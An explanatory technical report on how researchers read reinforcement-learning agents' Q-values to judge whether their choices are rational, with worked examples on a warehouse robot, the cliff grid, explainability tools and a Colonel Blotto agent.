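# Judging whether a reinforcement-learning agent's choices are rational from its Q-values

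## What Q-values are, and four meanings of a rational choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many of these agents store a Q-value for each action in each situation, which is an estimate of the total future reward that follows the action. Anyone with access to the agent can read its Q-values, and researchers use them to work out what strategy the agent has learned and whether its choices are rational. How much they can conclude depends on exactly what the Q-values estimate and which of several meanings of "rational" they have in mind.

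### States, actions and returns

Suppose a warehouse robot is at a junction with a parcel. Being at the junction is a state, and the robot has two actions there. It can drop the parcel in a nearby box, which earns a reward of 6 and ends the run, or drive to the loading bay, which earns 0. At the bay, it can load the parcel onto a van for a reward of 10 or leave it on the floor for a reward of 2. Either action ends the run.

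The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, driving to the bay and loading the van has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 6 from the near box. With γ = 0.5, the same plan has a return of only 5, so the near box is better. Which action is "best" therefore depends on the γ that the designer chose.

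A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The true Q-value of a policy π, written Q^π(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values of the actions that come next:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) · Q^π(s′, a′) ]

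Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy picks a′ in s′, and E is the average over any randomness in the environment. If the robot's policy at the bay picks the van or the floor with equal probability, driving to the bay is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.4.

The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the expected return of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Its Bellman equation has a maximum where the other has an average over the policy:

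Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

By this equation, the drive is worth 9 under Q*, compared with 5.4 under Q^π. The near box is worth 6 under both, so Q* ranks the drive first and Q^π ranks the near box first. Both rankings are correct, and a robot that leaves half its parcels on the floor does earn more by using the near box.

An inspector normally sees only the agent's learned Q-value, Q̂, which is the agent's current estimate of one of these two functions and may be very inaccurate.

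### How an agent learns the numbers

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps the estimates in a table and corrects one entry after each step:

Q̂(s, a) ← Q̂(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards its target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest-valued next action. Suppose the robot's table holds 6 for the near box, 4 for the drive, 8 for the van and 2 for the floor, and α is 0.5. The robot drives to the bay as a random trial and receives 0. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the entry for the drive moves halfway from 4 to 7.2, reaching 5.6. The robot then loads the parcel and receives 10, and the entry for the van rises from 8 to 9. The near box still has a higher entry than the drive, 6 to 5.6. On a second trip the target for the drive is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, its entry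 rises to 6.85, and the greedy action (the one with the highest learned Q-value) changes from the near box to the drive.

The target uses the maximum over the next actions, whatever the robot does next. Even if the robot had left the first parcel on the floor, the entry for the drive would still have risen to 5.6. Q-learning therefore approximates Q* rather than the value of the policy the agent follows while learning. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to Q* if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Practical training runs stop at some point and often hold α constant, so Q̂ normally differs somewhat from Q*.

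Tables stop being useful when there are so many states that the agent rarely meets the same one twice. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input, for instance the pixels of a video game, and outputs one Q̂ per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the same kind of target. In 2015 Google DeepMind reported a DQN that played 49 Atari games at about the level of a professional games tester. However, correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others, and the convergence proof for tables does not apply to DQNs.

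In an actor-critic agent, the actor holds the policy and picks the actions, while a separate critic estimates value and guides the actor's training. Some critics estimate only the value of states, so an inspector has no action values to compare. Other critics estimate Q-values, usually Q^π for the actor's current policy, but the actor can pick an action that doesn't have the highest Q-value.

### Four standards

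There are at least four things a person might mean by calling one of the robot's choices rational.

| Standard | The choice is rational if the action... | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | has the highest Q̂ in that state | the agent's estimates and its action |
| Optimality in training | has the highest Q* under the training reward, in the training environment | a solution of the training problem, or a good approximation |
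| Optimality in deployment | has the highest Q* in the environment of use | knowledge of the environment of use |
| Agreement with the designer's intention | serves what the designer wanted | a statement of the intention that does not come from the reward |

Self-consistency is the only one of the four meanings we can check by looking at the agent alone, but a self-consistent choice can still be a mistake. After the robot's first trip to the bay, its Q-values were 6 for the near box and 5.6 for the drive, so picking the near box was self-consistent. It was still the wrong choice for the training problem, where the drive is worth 9.

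If training continues until the robot reliably drives to the bay and loads the van, its choice meets both criteria. Suppose the robot is then deployed in a second warehouse, where half the time the van is missing and the parcel ends up on the floor. The drive is worth 5.4 there, less than the near box, so the choice that was optimal in training is no longer optimal in deployment.

A choice can be rational in the other senses and still go against the designer's intention. Suppose the designer wanted fragile parcels to go into the near box, where a worker repacks them, but wrote a reward that gives 10 for any parcel on the van. In a warehouse where the van is always present, a robot that drives a fragile parcel to the van acts on its own estimates and collects the most reward available in training and in use, but it does what the designer hoped to prevent. Even accurate Q-values would not reveal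 the problem, because they are forecasts of the reward as written.

A choice can be optimal without being self-consistent, so self-consistency is not a minimum requirement for the other meanings in the table. The robot's first drive to the bay was a random trial, made when its Q-values were 6 for the near box and 4 for the drive. The choice went against the robot's own estimates, but it was optimal. Agents need such trials to find out about actions they have underrated. Under the usual scheme, called ε-greedy, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that under an earlier set of axioms for rational agents, by Sunehag and Hutter, ε-greedy exploration counts as irrational, which excludes many of the algorithms in common use.

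Authors sometimes treat two of the standards as the same. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) assumes rational agents, meaning that they follow optimal policies, and restates this as agents that "choose actions according to their q values". This is harmless in a theoretical paper, because the Q-values are the optimal ones. But a trained agent can choose actions according to its Q-values and still not follow an optimal policy if errors remain in Q̂.

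### Beliefs or facts

None of the four standards is the single correct meaning of "rational". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the use of the term and found no unified definition of a rational agent, partly because AI researchers borrowed the idea from fields that disagree about it. Economists tie rationality to consistent preferences and maximising utility, philosophers ask whether beliefs and actions are justified, and psychologists still debate whether people's mental shortcuts are irrational.

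The survey also sets out four goals that the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguished:

- A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every action.
- A calculatively rational agent would get to the best choice eventually, perhaps too late to use it.
- Bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea, means settling for the first option that is good enough.
- A boundedly optimal agent does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources.

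Bounded optimality, the last of these, would change some verdicts on Q-learning agents. A small network that misranks two actions has made an error when judged against Q*, but it may still have done as well as any network of its size could. The fair comparison under bounded optimality is with other agents of the same size and training, which is much harder to make than showing that a ranking is wrong.

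For reading Q-values, the most useful distinction is between rationality relative to the agent's information and rationality relative to the facts. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi summarise a related philosophical dispute about belief. Internalists hold that a false belief can be rational if the person has good reasons for it, while externalists hold that factors outside the person's mind can also affect whether it is rational. In decision theory, someone who acts sensibly on mistaken beliefs can likewise count as rational. Self-consistency is also an internal standard, but a weak one, because it does not require the agent to have good grounds for its estimates.

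Qian and colleagues define rationality objectively. They call an action perfectly rational if it maximises the true value in deployment, whatever the agent's estimates were, and they measure how much value an agent loses by choosing imperfectly. They prefer this standard because training is so large and opaque that looking inside the agent may be intractable, and because measuring behaviour shows more directly how agents will affect people.

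The second reason seems right to me as far as it goes, but the first is weaker for an agent that exposes its Q-values, because we can see at least some of what the agent bases its choices on. Even so, we can learn only a little about the agent's beliefs from Q̂, because it combines the expected rewards, the likely next states and the agent's later choices into a single number. If the robot's entry for the drive is too low, we can't tell from the number alone whether the robot has underestimated the reward for loading, seen the van missing on a few unlucky runs, or just not made the trip often enough.

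### Two correct answers on the cliff grid

Even with a standard settled, an inspector can still go wrong by mistaking one kind of Q-value for another. The textbook demonstration is a grid with a cliff. In *Cliff Walking*, the version in the Gymnasium library of test environments, the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff. According to the documentation of EnvPool's *toy text* environments, the board has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom-left corner, the goal in the bottom-right corner and the cliff in the ten cells between them. A fall sends the agent back to the start, and a run ends only at the goal. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

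The shortest safe route goes up one cell, right eleven cells along the edge of the cliff, and down one. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. From the sixth cell in that edge row, the goal is seven steps away, so Q* for going right is −7. Going up or left adds two steps, so Q* for either is −9. Going down gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start, where the best return is −13, so its Q* is −113.

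Now let the agent learn with ε = 0.1, so that on 10% of its steps it moves in a random direction. Q-learning learns the values above, because the maximum in its target takes no account of future random moves. SARSA, a close relative whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, has a different target:

Q̂(s, a) ← Q̂(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. When a random move takes the agent over the edge, the loss lowers the estimated value of walking along the edge. SARSA therefore estimates Q^π for the policy the agent is following, and learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

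By a rough count, the edge route returns about −45 per completed run, while a route one or two rows higher returns about −18 to −20. On any step, each of the four directions has a 2.5% chance of being chosen at random. Eleven cells on the edge route border the cliff, including the start cell, so about 24% of attempts end in a fall. That works out to about 0.32 falls per completed run, which lose 32 points on top of the 13 lost to steps. The higher route takes 15 or 17 steps and is exposed mainly at the start cell, where falls lose about 2.6 points on average. Wasted steps make all these figures slightly worse.

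At the sixth cell, the top two actions are going up and going right. Going up immediately and going right then up both reach the goal in nine steps through the next row, but the second route involves one more step beside the cliff, with a 2.5% chance of losing about 110 points. Going up is therefore ahead by nearly three points under the policy with random moves. The order is reversed in a Q-learning table, where going right is ahead by two points.

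Each table is correct for the policy it evaluates. Which of the two agents is rational depends on whether the random moves are part of the problem. If the agent must keep making them, the upper route is the better choice, and the SARSA agent collects more reward per run during training. If the designer switches them off for deployment, the Q-learning agent follows the edge for a total reward of −13, while the SARSA agent loses extra reward on a detour it no longer needs. If the designer gradually reduces them to zero during training, both methods learn the edge route.

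The verdict reverses again when the grid is slippery. In the slippery variant that EnvPool describes, each move goes in the intended direction or in one of the two directions at right angles to it, each with probability 1/3. If an agent keeps its Q-learning table from the non-slippery grid, its estimate for going right at the sixth cell is still −7, but that move now ends in the cliff one time in three. Going up is the only action there that cannot end in the cliff.

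An inspector should first establish which policy a displayed Q-value evaluates, including any random moves, and in which environment. Someone who mistakes the SARSA table for an estimate of Q* will conclude that the agent has failed to find the shortest path. Conversely, someone who reads the Q-learning table as a forecast of what the exploring agent will earn will expect −13 from the start state, see the agent collect about −45, and conclude that the table overestimates, even though it contains no error.

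## How researchers read a strategy off Q-values

A researcher who knows which policy a set of Q-values evaluates, and in which environment, still has to work out from the numbers what the agent does. The cliff grid has only 148 Q-values, four for each of the 37 cells the agent can act from, but a video game has more possible screens than anyone could look through. Most reading methods therefore choose which Q-values to compare, and each needs some assumption before the comparison supports a conclusion about the agent.

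### Rankings and gaps within one state

The simplest method is to find the action with the highest learned Q-value in a given state. A greedy agent takes that action, so repeating this in enough states recovers the whole policy. In the Q-learning table for the cliff grid, "right" has the highest value in the first eleven cells of the row beside the cliff, and "down" has the highest value in the twelfth. The strategy is therefore to follow the edge until the goal is directly below.

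This works only if the agent acts on the ranking, which exploring agents and actor-critic agents don't always do. The inspector also has to know what counts as a state for the agent. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) trained agents to play Frogger, an arcade game in which the player moves frogs across a road and a river. Their agents perceived only one item, such as a car, a log or water, in each of four directions. Many positions on the screen therefore share one row of Q-values, and the ranking in that row is a compromise between them.

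The action gap measures how far apart the best and next-best actions are in Q-value, which a ranking leaves out. At the sixth cell beside the cliff, going right has an optimal Q-value of −7 and the next-best actions have −9, so the gap is 2. An inspector would conclude that going up loses two points, but that is the loss from going up once and playing perfectly afterwards. An agent that went up at every opportunity would never reach the goal. The size of a gap also depends on the units of reward, so doubling every reward doubles every gap without changing the strategy.

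The gap does not measure how sure the agent is, because a Q-value carries no information about how reliable the estimate is. Groß, Klauck and colleagues come close to reading the gap this way in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, where they interpret Q-values as the confidence to execute an action. In the cell directly above the sixth edge cell, going right and going down both lead to the goal in eight steps, so the gap is zero even in a table without any errors, although nothing about the two routes is uncertain. One lucky run early in training can also produce a large gap that further experience would remove.

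### States where the choice matters most

If there are too many states to inspect, one solution is to look only at those where a wrong action would be expensive. The usual measure of a state's importance is the spread between its highest and lowest Q-value:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this formula to Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, who used it to make short video summaries of an agent's behaviour. Their program compares the Q-values in each state the agent passes through, keeps the states with the largest spread while avoiding near-duplicates, and shows a clip around each. Viewers then infer from the clips how the agent behaves when a lot is at stake. The survey also describes VIPER, which approximates a neural network's policy with a decision tree and chooses its training examples by the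 value of the state minus the lowest Q-value, which for a greedy agent equals the spread.

Other researchers use the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call a state critical if this gap is large. They too cite Amir and Amir for their measure, so the literature is inconsistent about what the original measure was. The choice matters on the cliff grid, where the sixth edge cell has a spread of 106, because stepping off the cliff is worth −113, while the cell above it has a spread of 2. Their action gaps are 2 and 0. The edge cell is therefore far more important than its neighbour when judged by spread, but only slightly more important when judged by action gap, because three of its four actions are nearly as good as each other.

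The spread seems the better measure if the agent might take the worst action, for instance because it still makes random moves. If the agent always chooses among its top few actions, the gap is closer to the value it would lose through a realistic mistake.

Both measures assume that the Q-values of the rejected actions are roughly accurate. This is less likely to hold for the spread, because a mostly greedy agent seldom takes the action it ranks last and so has little chance to correct that estimate. A state can look critical only because the agent had one bad result from an action there and never tried it again. The clips are also a biased sample of the agent's play. Sequeira and Gervasio describe them as representative of its best performance, so they are a poor guide to how it plays the rest of the time.

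### Maps over all states

In a small enough environment, an inspector can draw everything instead of selecting what to show. Groß and colleagues built a tool that does this for Racetrack, a benchmark in which a car has to reach a goal on a grid without hitting a wall. A state consists of the car's position and velocity. The car's nine actions are to accelerate by one unit in any of eight directions or to keep its velocity. The road is slippery, so an acceleration sometimes has no effect.

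The user selects a set of positions and velocities. The tool runs each combination through the network and draws a symbol on the map for the result. There are three kinds of symbol:

- A drop shape points in the direction of the action with the highest Q-value.
- A second drop shape points in the average of all the directions, weighted by their Q-values.
- A "Q-Glyph" shows all nine Q-values, with a spike for each direction of acceleration and a ring in the middle for keeping the velocity.

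In the largest speed test, ten networks took 3.2 seconds to evaluate every free cell of a maze at 121 velocities, about 733,000 evaluations in all.

A map can show patterns that are not visible in any single state. On a track with several goals, Groß and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random training seed. One had found the upper-left goal first, and its map showed the car heading there from the middle and right of the track, in places driving backwards past closer goals. The other network generally drove to the nearest goal but left the car standing still in a few cells. An average score for each network would not have revealed either pattern.

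The weighted average can make an agent look indifferent when it isn't. If accelerating left and accelerating right both have a Q-value of 80 and the other seven actions have 0, the two directions cancel out and the tool draws a black circle, the same one it draws when all nine actions have equal values. A driver who has to swerve around an obstacle on one side or the other is in the first situation, where a false impression of indifference would do the most harm.

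Another problem is that the networks produced some impossible Q-values. Rewards in this version of Racetrack lie between −100 and 100, and the true Q-values must too, but some of the networks' values were below −1500. By default, the tool therefore treats any value below −100 as −100, which makes the map legible but also makes actions valued at −150 and −1500 look identical. A later section discusses how much can be concluded from the order of the Q-values when the values themselves are impossible.

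An inspector who treats a map as a description of the agent's strategy assumes that the network has learned something about every state on it. But the network returns nine numbers for any position and velocity, including combinations the car never reached in training. A strange patch on the map may be a weakness in the policy or a place the car can never reach. Someone has to check whether any run leads there to find out which it is.

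### Along an episode

The tool also lets the user start a run from any state on the map and step through it with the Q-values displayed above each position. The user can then check whether successive Q-values are consistent. The estimate for the action taken should be close to its target in the Q-learning update, and the difference is called the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the warehouse robot sets off for the loading bay with an estimate of 9. Normally it arrives in a state worth 10, and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. One day the van is missing, and the robot's best option is to leave the parcel on the floor, which is worth 2. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 9 = −7.2, and a plot of the highest Q-value at each step falls from 9 to 2 instead of rising to 10 as usual.

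An inspector who sees such a drop will look for an event that explains it, and here there is one. But the plot would look the same if the van had been there and the network had underestimated that view of the bay. If the environment involves chance, drops also occur when every estimate is exact, although the errors should then average to zero over many visits. It therefore takes repeated runs to tell whether the agent's forecast was wrong, because a single run can show only when it changed.

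### Over the course of training

Researchers can also save the Q-values at intervals to watch a strategy form. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, studied agents that learn to attack simulated computer networks. At each stage, they averaged the Q-value of every action over all the states visited. The averages were close together at first, but later a few were higher than the rest. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploring to using preferred tactics.

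The interpretation assumes that an action with a high average is one the agent tends to choose, which need not be true. Here are three actions in two states that the agent visits equally often:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value in state 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Q-value in state 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Action C has by far the highest average, but a greedy agent never takes it. The averages can also all rise without any change in the estimates, if the agent starts spending more time in states where all the actions are valuable. It would be safer to plot how often each action has the highest Q-value alongside the average.

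The early part of a training curve partly reflects the Q-values the designer chose to start with. Sequeira and Gervasio started two of their three Frogger agents with every Q-value at 5,000, the same as the reward for getting a frog to a lily pad. This encourages exploration because every action looks excellent until the agent tries it. An entry that is still 5,000 late in training probably belongs to an action the agent has never taken.

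Q-value estimates can get worse late in training. Groß and colleagues compared a fully trained network with a copy saved after 70% of the episodes. In several maze positions, the earlier copy moved the agent towards the goal, while the final one kept it still. The Q-values in the undecided regions had changed only slightly, but in favour of the wrong action. They concluded that the earlier copy was the one to use.

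### Statistics of the agent's experience

You can't tell from a Q-value alone whether it is based on three visits or three thousand. Sequeira and Gervasio therefore have the agent also record how often it visited each state, how often it took each action there, and which state came next. From these records and the Q-values, they extract "interestingness elements", situations that are likely to help a person understand the agent.

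The most basic of these are frequent and infrequent situations, which come directly from visit counts. Frequent ones are examples of typical behaviour. Infrequent ones are harder to interpret, because the agent may have explored too little or learned to stay away. One of the Frogger agents received a penalty of 10,000 for falling in the river, compared with 200 for the others. In 2,000 test games it never fell in or got past the first level. River crossings would presumably be rare in its history because of the penalty rather than a lack of training.

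Execution certainty measures how evenly the agent spread its choices in a state:

ξ(s) = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i / ln N

Here p_i is the share of visits on which the agent took action i, and N is the number of actions. The result is 0 if the agent always took the same action and 1 if it took every action equally often. With four actions and shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it is about 0.12. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that high values mark situations where the agent needs more training or might ask a person for help. Whether this holds depends on when the agent collected the counts. If they include training, a high value may only mean that the agent tried everything early on and then settled on one action. Sequeira and Gervasio defend including training because it captures situations that were hard to learn, and they mention the learned policy or the Q-values as alternatives to the counts.

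The remaining elements combine values with transitions. A state is a local maximum if its highest Q-value is at least as large as that of every state the agent has seen follow it, and a local minimum if its highest Q-value is no larger than that of any of those states. Maxima are often goals, and minima tend to be difficult situations. The program then searches the recorded transitions for a likely path from a minimum to a high-value maximum, which produces a short clip of the agent getting out of difficulty. This comes closer to a strategy than any single state does, but the program assembles the path from separately recorded steps. If the agent perceives different situations as the same, as in Frogger, the program can join steps that could not follow one another.

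### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

All these methods take the Q-value as a single number. Sometimes the reward itself has parts, and then the estimate can have the same parts. If the designer writes the reward as a sum over types c, the Q-value is a sum as well:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Each Q_c is the expected future reward of one type. The designer has to define the types before training, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each.

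The components have to share one policy. Suppose the warehouse robot's designer separates the reward for loading the van from the reward for leaving a parcel on the floor. If each component assumed the best action for its own type of reward, the drive to the bay would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the van and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the floor, a total of 10.8. No robot can collect that with one parcel. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, avoid the problem by first finding the next action a* with the highest total and then using it in every component's update:

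Q̂_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ · Q̂_c(s′, a*)

With this rule the van component is 9, the floor component is 0 and the sum is correct.

To explain why an agent chose one action over another, the inspector subtracts each component of the rejected action's Q-value from the same component of the chosen action's. In the 2023 paper's robot-arm task, the agent earns reward for picking up objects of the right shape in a set order of colours. It chose a blue cube, with a colour value of 0.557 and a shape value of 0.516, over a red cube with values of 0.017 and 0.745. The differences are +0.540 for colour and −0.229 for shape, so the blue cube's higher colour value outweighed its lower shape value.

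The component differences must add up to the difference between the totals, which here is 0.311. Checking this reveals a sign error in the paper's example. For the comparison with another blue cube, the paper lists a shape difference of −0.09, but the values give +0.09. With the wrong sign, the chosen cube would be worse on both components.

The same group's 2024 paper applies the method to Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots. The agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling in a hole. Suppose that in one state the components for two of its actions are as follows:

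| Action | Gopher component | Ground component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| LEFTFIRE | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The totals show only that LEFT is ahead of LEFTFIRE by 0.349. The components show that LEFT's whole lead comes from the gopher, and that LEFTFIRE is slightly better for filling holes. The gopher difference is about half the value of a hit, and the ground difference is about a third of the value of filling a hole.

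Lu and colleagues found that the gopher component accounted for their agent's choice of LEFT in a state like this. They suggest that the agent was moving into position to hit the gopher and fill the hole at the same time, for a double reward. That is plausible, but the components don't establish it, because they would look much the same if moving left led to more ordinary hits later.

### Splitting a Q-value by time

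A component can tell an inspector what kind of reward the agent's estimate consists of, but not when the reward should arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the estimate by time step instead. Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split into steps, the two estimates are:

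- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes collect 4 points before discounting. Down is ahead only because its rewards come sooner, and the two would be tied if the designer had set γ to 1. A reader can't learn either fact from the Q-values 3.26 and 3.52 alone, and two nearly identical routes could also produce those values.

For each action, the network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for the total reward after that. To update this series, the algorithm takes the reward just received and appends the discounted series for the best action in the next state. It then adds the last two entries together to keep the length the same. When the warehouse robot receives 0 for driving to the bay and its estimate for loading the van is 10, which is discounted to 9, the series for the drive becomes 0, 9.

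Towers and colleagues also tried training the network on the sum alone, but it did not learn the right series. This makes sense because infinitely many series have the same sum. For the same reason, nobody can recover the timing from an ordinary agent's Q-values.

They therefore retrained existing DQN agents for three Atari games to produce the series. In one set of runs with 25 steps, the new agents scored at least as well as the originals: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. For the explanations, they used agents that predicted 40 steps.

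In one Space Invaders state, the series had sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, where the agent expected to hit an alien. A third peak covered steps 23 and 24, and a fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. Because these agents learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, and hits only add points, Towers and colleagues interpreted the height of a peak as the probability of a reward at that step. This interpretation doesn't work if rewards can be negative, because an expected reward of 0 might then mean that nothing will happen or that a gain and a loss are equally likely.

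Subtracting one action's series from another's shows what the choice changes. In the submarine game Seaquest, researchers compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward sooner, doing nothing brought one slightly later, and after that the two series were the same. This suggests that an agent that doesn't fire now will fire a moment later. A small action gap alone could also have come from two completely different plans that happened to have similar totals.

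### Parts of an estimate

Splitting a Q-value does not make it more accurate. Suppose the warehouse robot moves to the second warehouse, where the van is missing half the time. It still estimates the drive at 9 for the van component and 0 for the floor, or as the series 0, 9. The true components are 4.5 and 0.9, and the true series is 0, 5.4. Both explanations describe the robot's estimates correctly, but those estimates will stay wrong until it learns from experience there.

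The components of a Q-value can also be wrong when their total is right. If an action's gopher component is too high by 0.3 and its ground component is too low by 0.3, the errors cancel and the agent chooses correctly, but the explanation of its choice is false. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition is correct. In the robot-arm example, both objects were cubes, yet their shape values differed by 0.229. The agent may have expected a better grip on one of them or different later rewards, or the estimate may have been wrong.

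A component's name also doesn't guarantee that the network bases its estimate on the thing named. Lu and colleagues used a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. For the ground component in Gopher, it highlighted the scoreboard, which changes when the agent fills holes but doesn't cause the reward. This suggests that the network may not base its "ground" estimate on the ground, but it isn't proof, since Milani and colleagues warn that people draw highly subjective conclusions from such images.

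Decomposing a Q-value by time step makes the estimate easier to test. If the series peaks at step 6, that prediction can be checked six steps later, whereas a single Q-value of 3.52 gives little information about any particular moment.

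## A worked check: the strategy of a Colonel Blotto agent

Most environments are too large to solve exactly, so an inspector can seldom compare a strategy read off Q-values with the right answer. We can make that comparison for the agent in *Reinforcement Learning Agents in Colonel Blotto* (Noel, 2022), because the game is small enough to work out by hand. Noel trained a Q-learning agent on Colonel Blotto, a game that Émile Borel proposed in 1921, and inferred the agent's strategy from the actions with the highest and lowest Q-values.

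### The agent and its ranking

In this version of the game, two players each divide 10 coins among 3 fields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever puts more coins on a field wins it, and whoever wins more fields wins the game. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. If the order of the fields counts, there are 66 ways to divide the coins. The agent's opponent chose one of the 66 uniformly at random in every game.

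The agent played 1 million games with a step size of 0.1, and made a random move in 20% of them. A game consists of a single move, so there is no next state to evaluate and the Q-learning update becomes:

Q̂(a) ← Q̂(a) + 0.1 · [ r − Q̂(a) ]

The discount factor has no effect, and Q^π equals Q* for every policy. The true Q-value of an allocation is its average reward against the random opponent.

After training, the four highest Q-values were for the allocations (4, 0, 6), (5, 0, 5), (0, 4, 6) and (6, 1, 3), which list the coins placed on the first, second and third fields. The four lowest were for (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0), (0, 8, 2) and (0, 0, 10). Noel concluded that the agent's preferred strategy was to sacrifice one field and split the coins almost evenly between the other two, which gives it the best chance of winning both. He also observed that the worst allocations put all the coins on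 one field and so lose the other two.

This sounds sensible, since two fields are enough to win and coins on the third look wasted. Three of the four best allocations fit the description, but (6, 1, 3) doesn't.

### The exact value of every allocation

The arithmetic in this check is this report's own, not Noel's. It counts how many of the 66 possible replies each allocation beats, draws with and loses to.

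Draws are the easiest to count. If the players tie on one field, they have the same number of coins left for the other two, so either each player wins one or they tie on both. If they tie on no field, one player wins at least two of the three. A game is therefore a draw exactly when at least one field is tied.

Suppose the agent puts a, b and c coins on the three fields. Then 11 − a replies match it on the first field, 11 − b on the second and 11 − c on the third, for a total of 33 − 10 = 23. The reply identical to the agent's allocation is counted three times, and every other matching reply is counted once. That leaves 21 different replies, so every allocation draws 21 times, and the reward for a draw cannot affect the order.

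To win, the agent has to take exactly two fields, because it can't have more coins than the opponent on all three. It takes the first two if the reply has fewer than *a* coins on the first field and fewer than *b* on the second, and there are *ab* such replies. The other two pairs of fields give *ac* and *bc* wins, so the total number of wins is *ab* + *ac* + *bc*.

For 5-5-0, the products are 25, 0 and 0. It wins 25 times, draws 21 times and loses the remaining 20, so it has 5 more wins than losses. Here are the results for all 14 types of allocation, with the number of ways to arrange each type over the fields:

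| Type | Arrangements | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3-3 | 3 | 33 | 12 | +21 |
| 4-4-2 | 3 | 32 | 13 | +19 |
| 5-3-2 | 6 | 31 | 14 | +17 |
| 5-4-1 | 6 | 29 | 16 | +13 |
| 6-2-2 | 3 | 28 | 17 | +11 |
| 6-3-1 | 6 | 27 | 18 | +9 |
| 5-5-0 | 3 | 25 | 20 | +5 |
| 6-4-0 | 6 | 24 | 21 | +3 |
| 7-2-1 | 6 | 23 | 22 | +1 |
| 7-3-0 | 6 | 21 | 24 | −3 |
| 8-1-1 | 3 | 17 | 28 | −11 |
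| 8-2-0 | 6 | 16 | 29 | −13 |
| 9-1-0 | 6 | 9 | 36 | −27 |
| 10-0-0 | 3 | 0 | 45 | −45 |

The best strategy against this opponent is to spread the coins as evenly as possible over all three fields. The last column equals 55 − (a² + b² + c²), and the sum of squares is smallest for the most even split. Sacrificing a field is worse because the player must then win both of the others, while a player with 4-3-3 can win on any pair. Two of the pairs give 12 wins each and the third gives 9, for a total of 33, compared with 25 for 5-5-0.

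### What the ranking got right and wrong

The correct top four are the three arrangements of 4-3-3 and any one arrangement of 4-4-2. None of these is in Noel's list. His first and third allocations, (4, 0, 6) and (0, 4, 6), are worse than 30 others, and his second, (5, 0, 5), is worse than 27. The best of his four is (6, 1, 3), which he lists last. It is the only one that doesn't sacrifice a field.

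The bottom of the list is much better. All three arrangements of 10-0-0 belong there, although "guaranteeing a loss" is a little too strong, since each draws against 21 of the 66 allocations. The fourth place should have gone to an arrangement of 9-1-0 instead of (0, 8, 2), which is a poor choice but better than nine other allocations. The warning against putting every coin on one field is correct.

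Noel's agent won significantly more games than its opponent, and he took this as confirmation that sacrificing a field is a winning strategy. The allocation 5-5-0 does win more often than it loses, but so do 42 of the 66 allocations. Noel also found that the agent was already ahead after about 200 games, when it would have made only about 40 random moves, fewer than one per allocation. An agent therefore doesn't need an accurate ranking of the allocations to beat this opponent.

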